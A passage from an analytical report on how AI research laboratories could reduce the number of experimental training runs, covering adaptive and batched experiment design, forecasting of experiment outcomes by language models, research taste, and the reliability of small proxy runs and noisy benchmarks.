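The laboratory's useful effects are as large as the noise, so *μ* is 1. After 1,000 single-change runs, even the best adaptive plan would misclassify about five changes on average. The bound doesn't reach zero until 4,000 runs.

*Adaptive Sensing for Estimation of Structured Sparse Signals* (Tánczos and Castro, 2018) describes a procedure that repeats each test only until the results clearly favour one verdict. With this procedure, the laboratory would still save runs. It would need about 12,000 single-change runs on average to have a 97% chance of naming all ten helpful changes, compared with 50,000 under a fixed plan, because it could dismiss a typical useless change after about 12 runs instead of 50. This fourfold saving is roughly what the theory predicts. Tánczos and Castro show that adaptation replaces the logarithm of the length of the list with the logarithm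 of the number of helpful items, and for this list the first is three times the second.

### Strong effects and effects that cluster

The limit applies to effects that are only just too small to find. Arias-Castro and colleagues also simulated 512 candidates, only one of which had an effect, using 64 measurements to find it and another 64 to estimate its size. When the effect was small, their adaptive methods did about as well as a fixed plan. Above a critical size, the error fell rapidly towards what the last 64 measurements would have given if the experimenter had known the location from the start.

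Davenport, Massimino and colleagues (2016), in *Constrained adaptive sensing*, estimate that squared error could fall by a factor of roughly (*n*/*k*) log *n*, or about 700 for the laboratory's list. They write that such gains require effects only slightly larger than the hardest size, but the guarantees require larger ones. One search method they cite finds a single item with 95% probability if its effect is at least about six times √(*n*/*m*), in units of the noise, while the bound on misclassified changes becomes uninformative at twice √(*n*/*m*). The gains are also in how accurately the effects are measured, which matters less to a laboratory that only wants to know which changes help.

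Choosing runs one after another doesn't help, even when effects are strong, if the experimenter can't concentrate the measurements on them. Davenport and colleagues prove this for measurements like those of a medical scanner, each of which responds equally strongly to every position. The laboratory's combined runs are similar, because every change is either on or off and no run can test one change harder than another. Once a factorial experiment has identified the ten helpful changes, further combined runs with only those ten would measure them no more precisely than further runs with all 1,000. Adapting the runs and combining changes are therefore partial substitutes. Adapting cuts the laboratory's 50,000 single-change runs to about 12,000, while a fixed plan that combines changes needs at most about 1,000.

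*Probabilistic Group Testing under Sum Observations* (2014) studies noiseless tests that count the target items in a chosen set. Its fixed plan removes at least half as much uncertainty as the best adaptive plan.

Adaptation helps more when one discovery shows where to look for the next. Tánczos and Castro give the example of a computer network in which all the faulty links meet at one machine. After finding one faulty link, an adaptive experimenter can check the other links at its two ends. A fixed plan gains little from knowing that the faults share a machine, because it could be any machine. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the adaptive experimenter needs fewer measurements by a factor equal to the number of faulty links. Adaptation has no such extra advantage when the faults are known to be next to each other in a line.

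The helpful changes to a training recipe may or may not be clustered. If most of them affect the same component, such as the optimiser, a laboratory that finds one should test the other changes to that component next. Nobody knows how common such clusters are in real lists of ideas, so the size of the gain from doing this is uncertain.

### When looking one step ahead is enough

An adaptive experimenter can choose the run with the best immediate value, which computer scientists call a greedy policy, or plan many steps ahead. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, identify a condition under which planning ahead can't help very much. A problem is adaptive submodular if the expected benefit of any given test never rises as more results come in:

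Δ(*e* | *ψ*) ≥ Δ(*e* | *ψ*′)

Here Δ is the expected benefit of test *e*, *ψ* is a set of results, and *ψ*′ contains those results and more.

If no test has a negative expected benefit either, a greedy policy achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected value of the best policy with the same number of tests. To see why, suppose the best policy uses *k* tests. At any point, running that policy from scratch would on average close the gap between its value and what the greedy policy has achieved so far. Expected benefits don't rise as results come in, so some test available now must close at least 1/*k* of that gap on average. The greedy policy always picks a test at least that good, so after *k* tests the average gap left is at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of the original, which is less than 1/e.

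A perfect planner can therefore get at most 1.58 times as much value as a greedy experimenter. The greedy experimenter is guaranteed at least 86% of the planner's value with twice as many tests as the planner, and 95% with three times as many. The guarantee weakens gradually as the experimenter gets worse at judging tests. Someone who always picks a test with at least half the best available benefit is still guaranteed 39%.

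The condition holds when results rule out hypotheses for certain, as on the string of lights, because a test can't rule out more of them later than it could have at the start. In noisy bisection, the greedy choice is to always test the midpoint, and it does even better than the guarantee. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) reports a proof by Jedynak and colleagues that this leaves the least possible entropy.

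In some problems, the experimenter doesn't need to adapt later measurements to earlier results. Golovin and Krause note that if the unknown quantities and the noise follow a joint normal distribution, the remaining uncertainty depends on which quantities the experimenter measured, not on the readings. An experimenter who only wants information can then plan every measurement in advance without losing anything.

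But adaptive submodularity fails when results are useful only in combination. Golovin and Krause give the extreme example of a treasure hunt in which several clues together give the location but each clue alone is worthless. They prove, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, that without adaptive submodularity, no efficient method can guarantee more than a tiny fraction of the best value on some problems.

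Milder failures are common in the laboratory's problems. The sceptical laboratory's later runs were worth more than its first, and on the list of 1,000 ideas, promising results can make another test of the same idea about twenty times as informative. The 63% guarantee covers neither case, although scoring a block of repeats as one experiment may recover most of the loss. The guarantee also doesn't cover problems where a test changes the thing under study, such as when a laboratory builds each new recipe on the last one.

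### Running many jobs at once

Working in rounds falls between a fixed plan and a fully adaptive one. The laboratory starts a batch of runs together, waits for all the results and then designs the next batch. The table gives the number of runs needed to find the highest stable learning rate when results have no noise, and the approximate number of single-change runs needed for a 97% chance of identifying all ten helpful changes.

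| Rounds | Finding the learning rate | Naming the ten helpful changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 62 | 22,000 |
| 3 | 28 | 18,000 |
| No limit | 10 | 12,000 |

In both problems, the second round provides most of the benefit. To find the learning rate in two rounds, the laboratory tests 31 evenly spaced values and then the 31 values inside the gap where training starts to fail. For the list, it tests every change 16 times, then tests the 140 or so that look best another 41 times each.

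Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity*, prove a general result of this kind. An experimenter wants to find the *k* most biased of *n* coins, and the gap between the last of these and the next coin is Δ. With *r* rounds and a permitted error rate δ, the number of tosses is at most proportional to

(*n*/Δ²) × (log⁽*ʳ*⁾ *n* + log(*k*/δ))

where log⁽*ʳ*⁾ means taking the logarithm *r* times, stopping if it reaches 1. For 1,000 coins and logarithms to base 2, this term is 10 with one round, 3.3 with two, 1.7 with three and 1 with four. Even for a list of any realistic length, five rounds are enough to reach the best possible growth rate.

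Their method discards a larger share of the coins each round. This is safe because the experimenter can toss each remaining coin more often as the list shrinks. Successive halving always discards half, so it needs 16 rounds to cut a list of 65,536 coins to one.

The result holds for the worst case, and the experimenter must know a minimum for the gap in advance. If some options are far behind and others are close, additional rounds can save more, because the experimenter can learn during the search how many runs each option needs. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) studies batches when the goal is to keep regret low, as in a clinical trial that treats patients in groups. It finds that adjusting batch sizes in response to earlier results improves the growth rate of regret by at most logarithmic factors.

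Research agents can also work separately, each adapting to its own results, and share those results only occasionally. *Communication-Efficient Collaborative Regret Minimization* (2023) notes that this is more powerful than working in batches. It cites *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction* (Tao, Zhang and Zhou, 2019) as showing that about log *K* rounds of sharing are enough to find the best of *K* options almost as reliably as possible. For 1,000 options, that is on the order of ten rounds.

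These results are encouraging for a laboratory that can run many jobs at once but has to wait for each one. Suppose its compute allows 500 runs at a time and each takes a day. The fixed plan for the list of 1,000 ideas would take 100 days. Results would arrive every day anyway, and by using them to choose the next runs, the laboratory could finish in about 25 days. Adapting takes extra time only if the laboratory has enough compute to do most of a fixed plan at once. For the learning rate, two rounds of 31 runs would take two days and use 62 runs, while ten rounds of one run would take ten days and save only 52 more runs.

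### Thinking faster than the runs finish

An AI experimenter might analyse a batch of results and design the next one in minutes. Suppose a human team needs two days for this and each run takes one day. The team completes ten rounds in 30 days and the AI experimenter almost 30. If the AI experimenter thought a thousand times faster still, it would complete hardly any more. The number of rounds can rise by a factor of at most

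1 + (thinking time per round / duration of a run)

which is three in this example. If each run takes two weeks, the factor is only 1.14.

In a search through a fixed list, going from 10 rounds to 30 would save few runs, because the first few rounds provide most of the benefit. The additional rounds matter more when each result suggests an experiment that nobody could have thought of before. A project that needs 30 such steps in a row would take the human team 90 days and the AI experimenter about 30 days, and extra compute for parallel runs would not shorten either time.

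This speed does not increase the number of runs that the laboratory's experiment compute can support. If human teams already keep the computers busy by working on several projects at once, faster experimenters would finish each project sooner but would have to work on fewer at a time.

A fast experimenter can also plan while waiting for results, for example by working out how to respond to each likely one. In an adaptive submodular problem, even perfect planning could achieve at most 1.58 times the value of choosing the best next run each time. Shortening the runs would help sequential work more, because a laboratory that can learn almost as much from a two-hour run as from a one-day run can fit 12 rounds into each day.

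## What prior knowledge and forecasting can save

Each minimum number of runs given so far assumes a particular prior. The laboratory with 1,000 ideas needs at least 179 single-change runs to find a helpful one because it starts with no reason to prefer any idea to another. If it had such a reason, the minimum would be lower. Once a laboratory designs its runs well, better prior knowledge is the main remaining way to reduce their number.

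### Raising the hit rate

A hit rate of 10% instead of 1% would cut the laboratory's minimum from 179 runs to 22.

An adviser could achieve this by recommending 80 of the 1,000 ideas, eight of them helpful. The adviser would have to recognise 80% of the helpful ideas while wrongly recommending only 7% of the useless ones. That advice provides about 0.023 bits of information per idea, while a single-change run provides at most 0.0071 bits. The advice therefore provides about as much information as testing the whole list three times, and it uses no experiment compute.

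An adviser who crosses out half the list at random leaves the hit rate at 1%, so a laboratory that wants only one helpful idea loses almost nothing. An adviser with mistaken beliefs can do more damage by crossing out most of the helpful ideas.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem shows

The best-known result about searching without prior knowledge is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They proved that all search methods that never test the same option twice do equally well when their performance is averaged over all possible problems.

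"All possible problems" means every way of assigning a score to each option, with each way equally likely. The scores of different options are then independent, so the results so far provide no information about the remaining options, and it can't matter which one the experimenter tests next.

In the search for the highest stable learning rate, assuming a single threshold rules out nearly all the possible patterns. Each of the 1,023 learning rates above the lowest could be stable or unstable, which makes 2¹⁰²³ patterns. Only 1,024 of these have a single threshold, with every value below it stable and every value above it unstable. Repeatedly halving the range finds the threshold in those patterns but is useless on nearly all the others. The assumption reduces the laboratory's uncertainty from 1,023 bits to 10 before the first run.

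So a search method can beat blind search only if its assumptions fit the problem. But the theorem doesn't imply that all methods do equally well on real problems, because real problems aren't a random sample of all possible problems. For example, nearby learning rates usually give similar losses, and a change that helps one language model often helps another. The theorem also doesn't limit how much better an experimenter with more knowledge could do than today's researchers. It counts only tests of new options, so it doesn't cover savings on repeated tests, such as dropping a weak recipe early.

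### Picking the best idea from a pool

Real forecasts are usually matters of degree, so it helps to have a model in which ideas vary in quality and the forecaster is partly right about each. Suppose the quality *q* of the ideas follows a bell curve with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1. The forecasts *f*, rescaled in the same way, have a correlation of *r* with quality. Then

*q* = *r f* + √(1 − *r*²) *u*

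where *u* is everything the forecast misses. If the laboratory picks the idea with the highest forecast, it selects for a high *f* but leaves *u* to chance, and *u* averages zero. The expected quality of its pick from *n* ideas is therefore

*r* × (the expected maximum of *n* draws from the bell curve)

The expected maximum is 1.74 for 15 ideas, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Forecasts that explain 49% of the variance in quality have a correlation of 0.7 with it, because the share explained is *r*². They already give 70% of the gain from perfect foresight, so better forecasts can raise the gain by a factor of at most 1.43.

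A longer list can partly make up for weaker forecasts. If forecasts have a correlation of 0.7 with actual results, the best-looking of 100 ideas averages 1.76 standard deviations above the mean, about the same as a perfect forecaster's choice from 15. But the benefit of adding ideas shrinks quickly, and going from 100 ideas to 1,000 raises the gain by only 29%.

Forecasts save more when the laboratory uses them to make a shortlist. Suppose its forecasts have a correlation of 0.7 with the ideas' true quality, and it runs accurate tests on the ten ideas with the highest forecasts out of 100. The best of the ten will average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, close to the 2.51 it could get by testing all 100. Without forecasts, the laboratory would have to test about 75 randomly chosen ideas to do as well, so the forecasts save around seven runs in every eight. Perfect forecasts would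 save only ten more runs, because the laboratory could then pick the best idea without testing any.

### When a few ideas provide most of the value

Under the bell curve, the best ideas are only moderately better than the good ones. One researcher Forethought interviewed instead expected a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few experiments account for most of the total value.

A simple example is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of an idea's value follows a bell curve. In the table, the natural logarithm of value has a standard deviation of 1. The forecasts correlate at 0.7 with quality in the bell-curve case and with the logarithm of value in the lognormal case.

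| Ideas in the pool | Bell curve: perfect pick (standard deviations above average) | Bell curve: *r* = 0.7 | Lognormal: perfect pick (multiple of average value) | Lognormal: *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.74 | 1.22 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 8.2 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 17 | 7.8 |

Long lists of ideas and good forecasts are both more valuable when the value of ideas has a heavy-tailed distribution. The best of 1,000 ideas is then worth twice as much as the best of 100. Perfect foresight would multiply the value of the 0.7 forecaster's pick by 1.7 with 100 ideas and by 2.1 with 1,000. That is still only about a twofold gain, though a more extreme distribution would allow a larger one.

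*Pseudocode for the model*, a plan for simulating how AI could speed up its own development, starts with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each has an expected gain in algorithmic efficiency and times for design, programming, running and analysis, all drawn from lognormal distributions. A team with taste *T* draws *T* experiments at random and does the one with the largest expected gain per unit of working time. Some forecasts of AI progress rely on a model like this.

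Taste in this simulation is therefore perfect foresight about a limited number of ideas. In the table's lognormal case, the 0.7 forecaster with 100 ideas does as well as a team with a *T* of about 22. The simulation has no counterpart to *r*, so a team can keep improving by raising *T*, even if real outcomes are partly unpredictable. The team also ignores how long a run takes when choosing. A note in the plan says that the choice would ideally account for run time, which matters a great deal when compute is scarce.

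Heavy tails also change how many times to test each idea. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) study experiments in which companies show two versions of a product to different users. The best strategy depends on whether most gains come from typical innovations or from rare, unpredictable large successes. According to *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026), they advise companies in the second case to test many ideas with fairly small samples instead of running a few highly precise experiments.

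When ten ideas on the laboratory's list each lowered the loss by 0.01, testing 250 ideas four times was worth eight times as much as testing all 1,000 once. Suppose instead that a single idea lowers the loss by 0.1 and the rest do nothing. The total benefit is the same, but the one useful effect is now ten times the noise, so a single run almost always reveals it. Testing everything once finds the idea almost every time, while testing 250 ideas four times finds it only one time in four, so testing everything once is now worth four times as much. A laboratory therefore needs a rough estimate of how large the rare successes are before it can decide how to divide its runs.

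### Forecasting the effect of a change

The correlation of 0.7 was measured in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), which tested five large language models on eight small tasks from past Kaggle machine learning competitions. Three of the models proposed and implemented changes to working programs. The researchers asked for half the changes to improve the score and half to worsen it, though the changes meant to worsen it still had to be plausible. Each forecasting model was given the current program, its score and the code for the change, and predicted the new score. The analysis covers 269 changes.

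The first three columns of results in the table are the study's own. One can calculate the last from the figures it reports.

| Model | Variance explained | Share of perfect gain | Correct direction | Actual change per unit of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 70% | 82% | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41% | 64% | 78% | 0.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 62% | 76% | 0.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 18% | 42% | 72% | 0.7 |
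| Kimi K3 | 13% | 36% | 69% | 0.6 |

Bansal and colleagues report that every model underestimates large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average. Any sensible forecaster would show this pattern when someone sorts the cases by outcome, because the largest outcomes are partly luck. A laboratory doesn't know the outcomes yet, so it has to sort by forecast. Sorted that way, the models overestimate the gains from changes they predict will help. When Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of one standard deviation, the average improvement is about 0.8.

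The correlation of 0.7 could be too low or too high as a guide to a real laboratory. It could be too low because the researchers ran each change only once, so an unknown part of the variation in results is noise that even a perfect forecaster could not have predicted. But half the changes were meant to do harm, which probably made the good and bad ones easier to tell apart than in a laboratory, where somebody thinks each idea will help. If half of the variation that Opus 5.5 predicted came from recognising the harmful proposals, its correlation among the rest would be about 0.57.

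Forecast accuracy also varies a lot between individual cases. One task is to predict which requests for free pizza on an internet forum succeed. Fable 5.1 proposed adding an input that shows whether the request's record names a giver, which almost reveals whether the request succeeded. Opus 5.5 predicted that this would improve the score by 2.96 standard deviations, and the actual improvement was 2.75. Kimi K3 predicted a slightly worse score. On a task about identifying dog breeds, Opus 5.5 predicted that stronger regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model simple) would lower the score by 1.29 standard deviations, but it raised the score by 1.00. A careful reader can work out some outcomes from the code, but others depend on how training happens to go.

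Prior knowledge also affects which ideas a model proposes. When the researchers asked for improvements, 88% of Fable 5.1's ideas raised the score, compared with 62% of GPT-6 Astra's and 52% of Kimi K3's. These rates are far above the laboratory's 1%, but the starting programs were average for their competitions, so they were easy to improve. None of the tasks involved training a language model, and no run could take more than 15 minutes.

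### Choosing between two published ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a language model could forecast the results of larger research ideas. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and asked the model which did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

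A model could score well on such pairs by recognising which method the paper is promoting, since researchers rarely publish a new method that loses. To check for this, Wen and colleagues compared accuracy on pairs where the newer idea won with accuracy on pairs where the older one did, and found it was similar. They also tested the system on unpublished ideas from another study, where it was right 63.6% of the time. This smaller advantage over guessing is probably closer to what a laboratory could expect with its own untested ideas.

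The same accuracy would help less with a list where good ideas are rare. Suppose a forecaster scores each of the laboratory's 1,000 ideas, and a helpful idea outscores a useless one 77% of the time. Suppose also that the scores of helpful and useless ideas follow bell curves with the same spread. The 100 ideas with the highest scores would then include about four of the ten helpful ones, so the hit rate would rise from 1% to 4%. At 64% accuracy it would rise to about 2.2%, and even at 90% only to about 7%. Useless ideas outnumber helpful ones by 99 to 1, so a small share of them can fill most of the shortlist. Still, a hit rate of 4% would cut the search for one helpful idea to about a quarter of its length.

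Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing to judge 45 pairs, with five of them judging each pair. The majority verdict was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). The researchers spent about nine minutes on each answer, and most had published on the topic they were judging. A difference of seven pairs is too small to show convincingly that the system is better. But the experts as a group did no better than guessing, which suggests that competent researchers may choose less well among plausible ideas than they think.

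The paper also reports that language models without this training do no better than guessing, but the scoring was harsh. The researchers asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted the pair as wrong if the model's answer changed. Random guessing would score only 25% under this rule. The untrained GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, so it may have had some skill that its inconsistent answers hid.

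### Learning from half a million runs

Research agents log many runs, which can be used to train a forecaster. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 497,056 programs that agents had already run on 17 machine learning tasks. Given a new program and a description of the data, the model predicts everything the program would print, including error messages and its final score. An agent can use these predictions to decide which programs to run.

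On 1,700 new programs, the predicted output matched the real output 77.9% of the time. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, which was much larger, was right 41.1% of the time. The predicted score was within 5% of the real one for 78.1% of the programs that had a score.

The second result is less impressive than it looks, because most programs for a given task get similar scores. Ko and colleagues also tried copying the score of the most similar program in the training data, and that came within 5% of the true score for 55.6% of programs. An agent often has to choose between two good programs whose scores differ by 1%, and a prediction within 5% can't separate them. Predicting crashes may be more useful, because an agent can fix a faulty program without waiting for it to fail.

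The new programs were for the same 17 tasks as the training data, so the test shows what a laboratory could gain by working on one problem for a long time. On a new problem, the laboratory would first have to do many runs to collect training data.

### Knowing which results are predictable

Forecasts that are usually wrong can still save runs if the forecaster can tell which ones are right. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 15 language models and a group of human experts could predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right between 14% and 26% of the time and the experts about 20%.

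The experts and models also rated how predictable each result was without doing the experiment. The experts' predictions were right about 5% of the time for results they rated unpredictable and about 80% of the time for those they rated highly predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. An experimenter could use the experts' ratings to skip many of the predictable experiments and keep the equipment for the others, but the models' ratings wouldn't help in choosing which experiments to skip.

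These models date from around the end of 2025, and the experiments were in the natural sciences, so the results may be weak evidence of how well newer models judge AI experiments. Ko and colleagues found that their own model's predictions were more accurate when it was more confident, probably because they had trained it on the results of the same kind of run.

An experimenter who can't tell predictable results from unpredictable ones will overestimate the expected information gain of some runs and underestimate that of others. In Sehwag and colleagues' tests, background facts chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points, while background the models wrote themselves often lowered it.

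### When the answer key is expert opinion

Some benchmarks of research judgement use expert preferences because nobody has run the proposed experiments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

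At first the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Agreement was 68% after discussion, counting only judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher gave one at least two more points out of five than the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time on these pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and chance could explain the results of all the other models. Fable 5's agreement fell to 48% when it reasoned only briefly.

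Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra predicted real outcomes far better than chance in the study by Bansal and colleagues, so these scores don't show that models can't forecast experiments. A model could score badly on TASTE because it judges research poorly or because its criteria differ from those of the ten researchers. The low scores came partly from models giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions ruled this out. Removing the question raised the models' agreement with the researchers by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

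Experts can also agree with each other and be wrong. In Wen and colleagues' study, each researcher agreed with the majority of their group of five 75% of the time, yet the majority was right on fewer than half the pairs. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's own toss counts toward it. TASTE compares the answers with those of other researchers, so its 77% reflects views they share. But nobody knows whether the proposals they prefer would produce better results.

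### Where good priors come from

A laboratory can get a prior from its records of past experiments, without any new runs. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) explains how companies can use the results of thousands of past experiments to improve the estimate from each one. Suppose the measured effects of a laboratory's past changes have twice the variance of the noise. Then half of the variance comes from noise and half from real differences between the changes. If such changes have no effect on average, the laboratory should expect a similar change that appears to lower the loss by 0.02 to truly lower it by only about 0.01.

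Research taste may build up in much the same way. On this view, researchers acquire taste by seeing how their own and other people's experiments turn out, and lose it as they forget and as the field moves on to problems where old lessons no longer apply. If a researcher sees the results of 100 runs a month and loses 5% of what they know each month, their experience will level off at the equivalent of about 2,000 recent runs. To double that, they would have to see twice as many results, learn twice as much from each, or find lessons that stay useful for twice as long.

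This would limit what a laboratory can gain from better taste at fixed experiment compute, but AI systems could still have an advantage. A researcher mostly sees their own team's results, while a model could train on every log in the company. In a company with 50 teams that each do 100 runs a month, the model could learn from 50 times as many runs as a researcher who follows only one team. That gain would happen only once, because the model can't learn from runs that nobody has done.

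Supporters of this view also argue that reasoning about which experiment to do has sharply diminishing returns. They say that if more thinking only means generating more proposals and picking the best, the benefit grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of proposals. That is true for the bell curve, but in the lognormal case the value of the perfect pick doubled when the pool grew from 100 ideas to 1,000, faster than the logarithm. The simple model also leaves out that people refine their earlier proposals when they think for longer.

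### How much can more thought get from old results?

In the 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky was much more optimistic about what reasoning can achieve. In the story, a civilisation of unusually intelligent people receives a very slow message from another universe. They have years to think about each part, and they work out a great deal about the senders' world from very little data. Yudkowsky accepts that a bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, but argues that human science comes nowhere near this limit. In the best-known example, a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as the leading one.

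In a 2023 reply, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, the blogger titotal argued that a few such frames are compatible with many different laws of physics. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity's predictions differ from Newton's by only around one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to detect. The superintelligence could think of the right theory, but it would need other data to confirm it.

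The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Yudkowsky's example is mainly about having the right hypothesis on the list, while the reply is about choosing between hypotheses. In AI research, a more capable thinker could come up with new explanations and check them against old logs, which might hold a lot of unused information. But the logs can't show which explanation is right if all the remaining ones predict the same results for every logged run.

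In the forecasting studies, letting Opus 5.5 reason for longer raised the share of variance it explained from 35% to 49%, which would improve the average pick from a pool by 18%. Longer reasoning did not help GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. Training on past results had a larger effect in Wen and colleagues' study, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy from about 52% to 77%. When the same model was trained to write out its reasoning first, its accuracy was 48%, but it learned from its own examples, which may have contained poor reasoning.

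The older GPT-3.5 gained much less from the same 6,000 pairs, rising from 45.0% to 53.7%. Wen and colleagues suspect this was partly because its knowledge of AI research ended in September 2021, which would fit the view that taste goes out of date. But GPT-3.5 was also a weaker model, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from stale knowledge.

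## What small and unfinished runs tell about large ones

A laboratory can learn about an expensive run without finishing it, either by training a smaller model in the same way or by stopping the run early. Both cost much less than the full run, but neither directly measures its final result. How much they save depends on how noisy the results are and how well they predict the result of the full run.

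### How noisy training runs are

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 language models, using 25 sets of training data ("data recipes"), 14 model sizes of up to 1 billion parameters and three random seeds. At the largest size, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was as high as two percentage points for some recipes on most test tasks.

Scores also vary within a run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) scored 30 checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from the end of training of a 1-billion-parameter model. The scores on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, spanned 1.7 percentage points. The researchers also trained 20 models that differed only in their random starting values or in the order of their data. Scores varied between these models on mostly the same benchmarks where they varied between late checkpoints.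 A laboratory can therefore roughly estimate a benchmark's noise from a single run.

Loss is much steadier than accuracy. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, trained small language models with 124 million parameters and found that the final loss varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.006. Even with the same seed, runs on different machines differed by 0.01 to 0.02 in loss partway through training.

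The four helpful changes that Sengupta tested each lowered the loss by at least 0.019, so one or two runs would usually reveal a change of that size. But a reduction of only 0.002 is a third of the noise, and the laboratory needs at least 48 runs to detect it, even if it already knows the baseline's average.

### Benchmarks with more signal and less noise

A noisy benchmark can still be useful if the models' true scores are far apart. Heineman and colleagues calculate a signal-to-noise ratio for 30 benchmarks, using 465 language models. The signal is the gap between the highest and lowest scores among models trained with similar compute. The noise is the standard deviation of a model's score over its last few checkpoints. They divide each by the average score so that benchmarks with different scales are comparable.

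One study used the models from DataDecide to test whether a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio predicts how far one can trust small models. It measured decision accuracy, the share of all pairs of data recipes in which the recipe that did better on a small model also did better on the 1-billion-parameter model. Guessing would give 50%. Across benchmarks, decision accuracy had a correlation of 0.79 with the signal-to-noise ratio of the small models. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well.

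The researchers then tried three ways to raise the ratio, none of which needs more training. The first was dropping a benchmark's noisiest parts. On MMLU, a large multi-subject exam, keeping only the best 16 subjects raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. Many of the dropped subjects were probably badly made. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contain errors, half were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

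Averaging each model's score over its last few checkpoints raised decision accuracy for the average of the benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%.

The largest gains came from scoring benchmarks by how much probability the model gave to the correct answer, expressed in bits per byte of text, instead of by the number of correct answers. Even if a small model fails every problem in a difficult set, better training data still raises the probability it gives to the correct answers. The table compares the two measures when a model with 150 million parameters is used to predict the ranking at 1 billion parameters.

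| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, probability | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| Average score on all 30 | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77% | 84% |

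The mathematics results are less useful than they look, because the small models predicted the large models' probabilities but not their accuracy. When Magnusson and colleagues used the small models' probabilities to predict which large models would answer more questions correctly, the predictions were right about 80% of the time on two programming benchmarks, but remained close to guessing on two mathematics benchmarks.

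### How often small rankings hold

In DataDecide, ranking recipes by the average score of a 150-million-parameter model on ten benchmarks correctly predicted which of two recipes would score higher at 1 billion parameters for about 80% of pairs. Every model was trained on 100 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter, so compute grows with the square of the model's size, and the small run uses only about 2% as much compute as the large one.

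Prediction accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute spent on the small runs, but the amount needed varied between benchmarks. Results on an easy set of science questions could be predicted with 1/100,000 of the compute that some other benchmarks needed. A few benchmarks were hard to predict whatever the size of the small runs.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of training each recipe at several small sizes and extrapolating the trend. For the same compute, none was more accurate than ranking the recipes at a single small size. In principle, extrapolation can show that a recipe that is worse at small sizes will overtake another at larger ones, but in these experiments errors in fitting the trends probably cancelled out that advantage.

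### What more small runs can't teach

A proxy run is a small run used to predict a larger one. It takes little compute, but it is biased because some recipes suit small models better than large ones. Repeating the proxy run reduces the noise but not the bias.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the true scores of the recipes follow a bell curve at both sizes, with a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of *ρ* between the two sizes. Each run has noise σ. If the laboratory averages *k* proxy runs of each recipe, the correlation between that average and the true full-size score is

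*r* = *ρ* / √(1 + σ²/*k*)

As *k* grows, *r* approaches *ρ* but never exceeds it. The proxy runs provide −½ log₂(1 − *r*²) bits about the full-size score, so they can never provide more than −½ log₂(1 − *ρ*²) bits. The table uses *ρ* = 0.9 and σ = 0.5. With these values, a single proxy run ranks about 80% of pairs correctly, as in DataDecide.

| Runs of each recipe | Compute, in full-size runs | Correlation with true full-size score | Information (bits) |
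|---|---|---|---|
| 1 proxy | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 4 proxies | 0.08 | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| 50 proxies | 1 | 0.90 | 1.18 |
| Unlimited proxies | – | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| 1 full-size run | 1 | 0.89 | 1.16 |
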